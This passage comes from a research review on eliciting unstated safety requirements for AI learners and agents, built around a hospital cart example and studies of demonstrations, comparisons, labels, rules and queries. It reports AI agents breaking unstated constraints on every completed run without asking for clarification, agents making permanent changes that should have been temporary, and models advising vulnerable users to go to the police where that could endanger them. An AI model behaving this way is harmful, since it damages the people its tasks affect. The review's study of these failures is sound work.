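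People may also agree about what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it, as the severity ratings in *DisaBench* suggest. Lin and Brown show that such a group agrees only that the most permissive member's limit should not be exceeded. If three nurses would accept waking zero, two and five patients a month, they agree only that six is too many.

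## Which channel best brings out requirements that nobody states?

When a ward manager sends a new porter to the pharmacy at night, she doesn't mention that the patients are asleep, because the porter knows. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) explains such omissions using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers give only as much information as their listener needs. It also draws on relevance theory, which explains in a similar way why people leave shared background unsaid.

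So people are least likely to mention the conditions they live with every day. Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of a refugee without papers, who may ask how to feed a family without explaining how their legal status limits what they can do. A listener can sometimes still infer such limits. If someone describes an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, the simple solution probably isn't open to them. The porter's detour around the ward is a similar clue.

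Grice's principle covers requirements that seem too obvious to mention. It doesn't cover requirements that people can't put into words, such as the nurse's sense of how fast a cart may pass a bed, or those that nobody has thought of yet, such as keeping clear a corridor the emergency team needs when a dozen carts might block it. A channel that brings out one kind of requirement may fail to bring out another.

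### What requirements engineers have found

Software analysts have had to get unstated requirements out of customers for decades. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) compiles the standard advice from earlier books and papers. Interviews give a detailed picture of a person's goals and problems, but people often don't voice their tacit knowledge. Watching people work can reveal what they can't put into words. Prototypes, rough early versions of a product, help when the requirements are uncertain.

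These methods closely match the elicitation channels. Interviews collect rules, observation collects demonstrations, and prototypes give people something to label or compare. The advice is based on professional experience, though, and includes no estimate of how many requirements each method uncovers.

How often analysts use a method also doesn't match how well it reaches tacit knowledge. In *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), a survey of practitioners, 73% used interviews, 67% used facilitated meetings, 58% used prototypes and 41% used scenarios. Observation was the least common of the five methods surveyed. One likely reason is that interviews and meetings are probably the easiest way to collect many people's views.

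Observation can also miss requirements, because an observer sees only what happens during the visit. If the emergency team runs down a certain corridor once a month on average, an analyst who follows the porters for a week has about a one in five chance of seeing it.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

To compare the channels properly, it helps to describe them all in the same terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this by treating every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and the learner translates each option into a run, $\psi(c)$. If $r$ is the reward function the person has in mind, including any penalties for unsafe behaviour, the probability of the choice is

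$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. With two runs to choose from, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With every possible run in the set, it is the model that Scobee and Sastry used for demonstrations, apart from the bans. The table applies the idea to the cart.

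| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| A porter takes the long route | Every route the porter could have taken | No other route is better |
| A nurse picks one of two runs | The two runs | The other run is no better |
| A nurse disapproves of a run | Approve or disapprove | The run is worse than the one she expected |
| A nurse presses stop | Stop or do nothing | Standing still from now on is better than carrying on |
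| A manager states a rule | Everything she could have said | Runs that fit the rule are better, on average, than runs that fit anything else she could have said |

Queries don't need a row, because a query only determines which options the person gets.

In this model, a comparison can provide as much evidence as a demonstration. Suppose an engineer shows the nurse a 6-minute run past the ward and a 10-minute run around it. If she cares about time as much as the porter does, her choice of the slower run multiplies the odds that a rule about the ward exists by 56, as does one of the porter's detours. But on many of the porter's errands, no good route goes near the ward, while the engineer can show the nurse a run past it at any time.

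A choice therefore reveals a requirement only if the options differ in how well they meet it, the person notices the difference, and the learner can represent it. Many of the failures in earlier sections occur because one of these conditions isn't met. The porter going from the kitchen to the canteen has no reasonable option that breaks the rule, the nurse with a silent recording doesn't notice the noise, and a cart without a microphone can't represent it.

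Jeon and colleagues warn that when the learner can't observe the options a person is choosing between, it may be wrong about them. This is a serious problem for unstated requirements. Suppose the manager has time to give one rule and never considers the emergency corridor, but the learner assumes that she is choosing between "keep away from the wards at night" and "keep the emergency corridor clear". Passing a ward has a penalty of 4, and carts that follow only one of the rules would break the other on half of all nights. If blocking the corridor is harmless, the model predicts with $\beta = 1$ that she will choose the rule about wards 88% of the time. If blocking it has a penalty of 10, the prediction is 5%. When she gives the rule about wards, the learner therefore raises the odds that blocking the corridor is harmless, rather than having a penalty of 10, by a factor of about 19, even though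 her choice is no evidence about the corridor.

The framework also helps determine whether a learner gets more information from a demonstration or a comparison. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. A demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, keep off the rug and not get it dirty. A comparison between two runs that both reach the goal shows only that the person wants the robot off the rug. One demonstration therefore rules out more reward functions than one comparison.

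*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections, which looks like the opposite conclusion. But the proof allows comparisons between any two runs, whereas a demonstration only shows that a run is at least as good as others from the same starting point. The result is about full sets of comparisons and demonstrations, so a single demonstration can still leave less ambiguity than a single comparison. The proof also assumes that the relevant features are already listed. If noise isn't on the list, no number of comparisons will reveal how much people mind it.

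### The cart's three unstated requirements

The next table shows how each channel deals with an obvious requirement, one that people recognise on sight and one that nobody has foreseen.

| Channel | Quiet near the ward at night | Speed beside a bed | Room for the emergency team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes, on errands where the fastest route passes the ward | Partly: they show a speed that is acceptable | Only if an old habit happens to cover it |
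| Safety labels | Yes, once the cart has passed the ward on a recording with sound | Yes | Only if the recording shows the whole corridor |
| Comparisons | Yes, but without a limit | They show that slower is better, but not what is slow enough | Only if one of the two runs blocks the corridor |
| Written rules | Seldom, unless someone asks | Only vaguely | Only if a rule is broad enough |
| Queries | Yes, with one question | Yes, with about four | Only if the learner can pose the question |

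**Quiet near the ward.** Any channel can bring out this requirement, but asking takes the least effort. Any nurse can immediately answer a question about night trips past the ward. The manager's own list of rules will probably leave the requirement out, for Grice's reason. Demonstrations reveal it without anyone having to think of it, but they may take a long time if few errands make the porter choose between routes. Labels work quickly because the route past the ward earns the most reward, so an untrained cart takes it on its first night and the nurse can object the next morning. Labels reveal other obvious requirements that conflict with the task just as quickly. Comparisons show that the nurse prefers the quiet route, but they need a label or a limit as well.

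**Speed beside a bed.** Porters know how fast to walk past a bed without being able to state the speed. If they walk at 1.4 metres per second in the corridors and 1.0 beside the beds, that is good evidence that a limit exists, because slowing down takes extra time. It doesn't show whether 1.2 would be too fast, because a considerate porter may leave a margin. The porters may also slow down because the beds narrow the passage. A nurse's labels avoid both problems because she can watch the cart itself pass at several speeds. Four labels are enough for 15 settings if the learner chooses the speeds well, so the best method for this requirement is a query that shows her a run.

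A comparison would show only that the nurse prefers the slower of two runs. A rule such as "go slowly past the beds" leaves someone else to choose the speed. If a language model chooses it, it may be sensible, but it reflects the model's general knowledge of hospitals, not this nurse's judgement.

**Room for the emergency team.** Porters have never sent a dozen carts through the building at once, so their routes can't show how a fleet should behave. Demonstrations could still help in one way. Perhaps a trolley once blocked the emergency team, and porters have parked in an alcove ever since, although nobody remembers why. Porters walk an extra minute to reach it, so a learner could infer a rule that no interview would uncover. But the rule would be about where to park one trolley, and the carts could obey it and still bunch up while moving.

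A nurse would label the blocked corridor unsafe at once if she saw all of it and knew that the emergency team uses it. A recording from a single cart shows only that cart waiting behind another, which looks harmless. A comparison of two runs depends on the same conditions, and one of the runs must also include the blockage. A learner that considers one cart at a time would never select the blockage as a query, but an engineer can bring such cases to people's attention by simulating the whole fleet over many nights and showing them the strangest results, much as red-teaming finds harmful answers from a chatbot.

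One advantage of rules is that a broad rule can cover a case that nobody foresaw. "Never delay emergency care" forbids the blockage even if its author has never heard of delivery carts, whereas "Do not disturb patients" does not. But someone still has to recognise that a queue of carts in that corridor would delay emergency care. The broader the rule, the more it depends on the person or program that interprets it.

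### Studies that compare or combine channels

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For each kind, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 items and then trained an agent on that model. Descriptions and comparisons between them generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In others, including the swimming task, agents did significantly worse than those trained on the true reward.

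*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines descriptive feedback as information about features of behaviour, whereas the other kinds mostly concern single instances. Written rules are descriptive in this sense, but the result by Metz and colleagues isn't direct evidence for them, because the descriptions they tested weren't sentences. A script sorted similar states and actions into groups and gave each group its average true reward. Anyone who could do that for the cart would hardly need a cost model. The experiment suggests that information about whole groups of situations is very useful to a learner, but people may not be able to provide it.

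*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) has the closest comparison for side effects. The simulated robots knew their task but not what damage they might do on the way. In one environment, the penalty for breaking a vase was 5 on a carpet and 10 on a hard floor. The robots learned these penalties from a simulated person, who gave approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, or a pair of these.

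Corrections reduced damage with the least feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations needed less supervision but were less effective. Approval needed many more answers, and ranking also did worse than corrections. Both approval and ranking improved considerably when combined with corrections.

The order of feedback also mattered, and the better order depended on the task. In a box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections gave lower penalties with less feedback than the reverse. In the vase environment, where some damage was unavoidable, the robot did better with corrections first. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore let the robot choose which kind of feedback to request. It asks for whichever kind has been most informative so far, allowing for the effort involved and the chance of getting an answer, and occasionally tries the others. The resulting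 robots caused no more damage than those trained with the alternative methods, but they took longer. In a city navigation task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties.

The result for ranking is weak evidence about comparisons in general. The simulated person saw two actions and chose the safer one. If both were equally safe, the person chose at random, but the robot still recorded the other action as unacceptable. Suppose one of a robot's four moves would break a vase. Half of the possible pairs consist of two safe moves, and for each of those pairs the robot wrongly records a safe move as unacceptable. With a Bradley-Terry model, the robot would instead treat such random choices as a sign that the two moves are about equally safe.

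None of these studies measures whether people bring up safety requirements that they would otherwise leave unstated. Metz and colleagues generated the feedback with a script that had the true reward. Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated person knew the correct penalty for every action, noticed all damage and made no mistakes. Their robot also received the relevant features, such as whether there was a vase and whether the floor had a carpet. These experiments show how efficiently a learner can learn a requirement from someone who already has it in mind.

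The choice model does give a reason to combine channels. If two pieces of feedback are independent given the person's requirements, the learner can multiply their probabilities. Suppose an engineer assigns a 1% prior to a rule about the ward and 1% to the porter liking to chat with a colleague on the long route. After two detours, the probabilities are about 50% and 48%. Now the nurse labels a run past the ward unsafe. If she would do this 90% of the time under a rule and 10% of the time by mistake without one, the probability of a rule rises to 90%. Even a hundred detours could not easily separate the two explanations, but the nurse's label can because it doesn't depend on whom the porter likes to talk to.

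The calculation goes wrong if two sources miss the same requirement. A porter in soft shoes and a nurse watching a silent recording would both suggest that the cart can use the ward corridor, and multiplying their evidence would make the learner more confident in the same mistake.

### What language models infer without being told

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about hospitals, so it may already be able to infer that patients sleep at night. If models could infer most unstated requirements, people would have to supply only the unusual ones.

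The tests by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter let agents find the hidden requirements by looking around a simulated phone. In one scenario, two people want to listen to a podcast using one earphone each from a wireless pair. The agent should notice that the sound is in stereo and favours one side, and change both settings. The best model met every requirement in just under half of the scenarios but satisfied an average of 72.7% of the individual criteria, so many of its failures were partial.

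Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have discovered what it needed. Some agents acted without checking their surroundings, such as the calendar. Others turned on a feature but missed a setting it depended on, or made a permanent change that should have been temporary. Much of the problem was therefore that agents didn't look, which a better procedure might fix.

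The scores warrant some caution. The researchers revised scenarios to make leading models fail, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Agents couldn't ask the user questions. Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in showing that models have gaps to fill. The models tested are also no longer the newest, although newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.2, passed 33.7%.

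In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing the constraints from an otherwise identical task. They adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory. In each task, the agent had to stay within certain limits, for example by not opening protected information. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for a total of 20,160 runs including the other variants of the tasks.

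| Constraints in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents almost always obeyed a constraint when they knew about it. When they didn't know, they finished just as many tasks, but every finished run broke a constraint. A developer who measured only task completion would have missed these violations.

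These figures are strong evidence for stating constraints, but weaker evidence that models lack common sense. Huang and colleagues removed the constraints without checking whether a sensible person could guess them. Some may be like a hospital's rule about which lift to use, which a new porter would also break if nobody mentioned it. Agents need to ask about such rules, but these agents rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that requested clarification had received the full instructions, the success rate with missing constraints would have risen from zero to only 3.2%. Their compliance figures imply that agents asked for clarification in no more than about a tenth of these runs.

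Clarification helped more when the goal was missing, raising success from 12.5% to 36.6% by the same calculation. An agent without a goal can't easily continue, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent without a constraint can finish the job without noticing that anything was missing, as the cart does when it takes the short route past the ward.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested whether a model that infers someone's circumstances also acts on them. They wrote 400 messages in the voice of people with limited options, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. One is from a doctoral student in the United States who can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. The messages don't state the constraint, but people from the regions concerned recognised the writer's situation in 94.5% of a sample of 200.

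All 15 models scored lower for giving advice the user could follow than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. The gap was smallest for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best model overall, which scored 4.41 out of 5 for understanding and 4.17 for advice the user could follow. Its safety score was the highest of any model, but only 3.08. Some models, for example, advised people to go to the police in countries where this could put them in danger.

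The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash gave these scores, though it agreed well with annotators from the regions on a subset (kappa of 0.81). The hidden constraints also limit what the user can do, whereas a cost function limits what the system may do. The result is still relevant to broad rules. A model may be able to explain that a queue of carts would delay the emergency team but still plan a route that creates one. It would be safer to have the model write down the requirements it infers, let people check them, and then train or plan with them as explicit constraints.

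### Getting the questions from other people's experience

If agents seldom ask questions on their own, developers can build one designed to ask them. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents OntoAgent, which interviews people about the website they want. Before the interviews, it reads descriptions of other websites and arranges the issues that come up into a three-level tree, with broad areas such as content and style at the top, functions such as search in the middle, and details such as how to sort the results at the bottom. During an interview, OntoAgent asks about the most relevant detail it hasn't yet covered.

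Jin and colleagues tested OntoAgent on 101 simulated customers, each with a short request and a list of hidden requirements. The table shows the share of these requirements that each method brought out.

| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Style requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 13% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with a short interviewing prompt | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 with a list of common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
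| OntoAgent with GPT-5.1 | 69% | 55% |

The tree alone raised the share of unstated requirements brought out from 13% to 41%, half of the improvement over plain GPT-5.1. Better ordering of the questions accounted for most of the rest. With six other language models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent brought out between 55% and 68% of these requirements. Its largest advantage over the other interviewers was in style, which they hardly asked about.

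The test conditions favoured this approach. The tree came from the training half of a collection of website descriptions, and the simulated customers came from the test half, so the hidden requirements were probably of familiar kinds. The customers also knew their requirements and only had to be asked the right question, which is closer to the example of the sleeping ward than to that of the speed beside a bed. The test also covered website features, not safety requirements.

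In a small study, six students with software engineering backgrounds played a salon owner or a ski resort manager. They rated OntoAgent's ability to draw out requirements at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the next best method. These ratings are opinions about the interview, and the participants couldn't judge it on requirements that neither they nor the interviewer had thought of.

The method still suggests a way to find some requirements that nobody in a particular hospital has foreseen. Another hospital may already have had carts in its emergency corridor. If an interviewer's tree included incident reports from many hospitals, the interviewer could ask the manager how the carts will keep out of the emergency team's way. She would see the problem immediately, though she would never have raised it herself. This wouldn't help with a hazard that is new to every hospital, which only a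 simulation or a trial could reveal.

A safety interviewer would also have to keep asking about an area after the person says they have no more requirements there. When several questions in one area turn up no new requirement, OntoAgent asks whether the person has any others there, and if the answer is no, it skips the rest of that area. This made interviews about websites more productive. But a ward manager who has never thought about a dozen carts would also answer no, and the interviewer would never get to the question about the emergency corridor.
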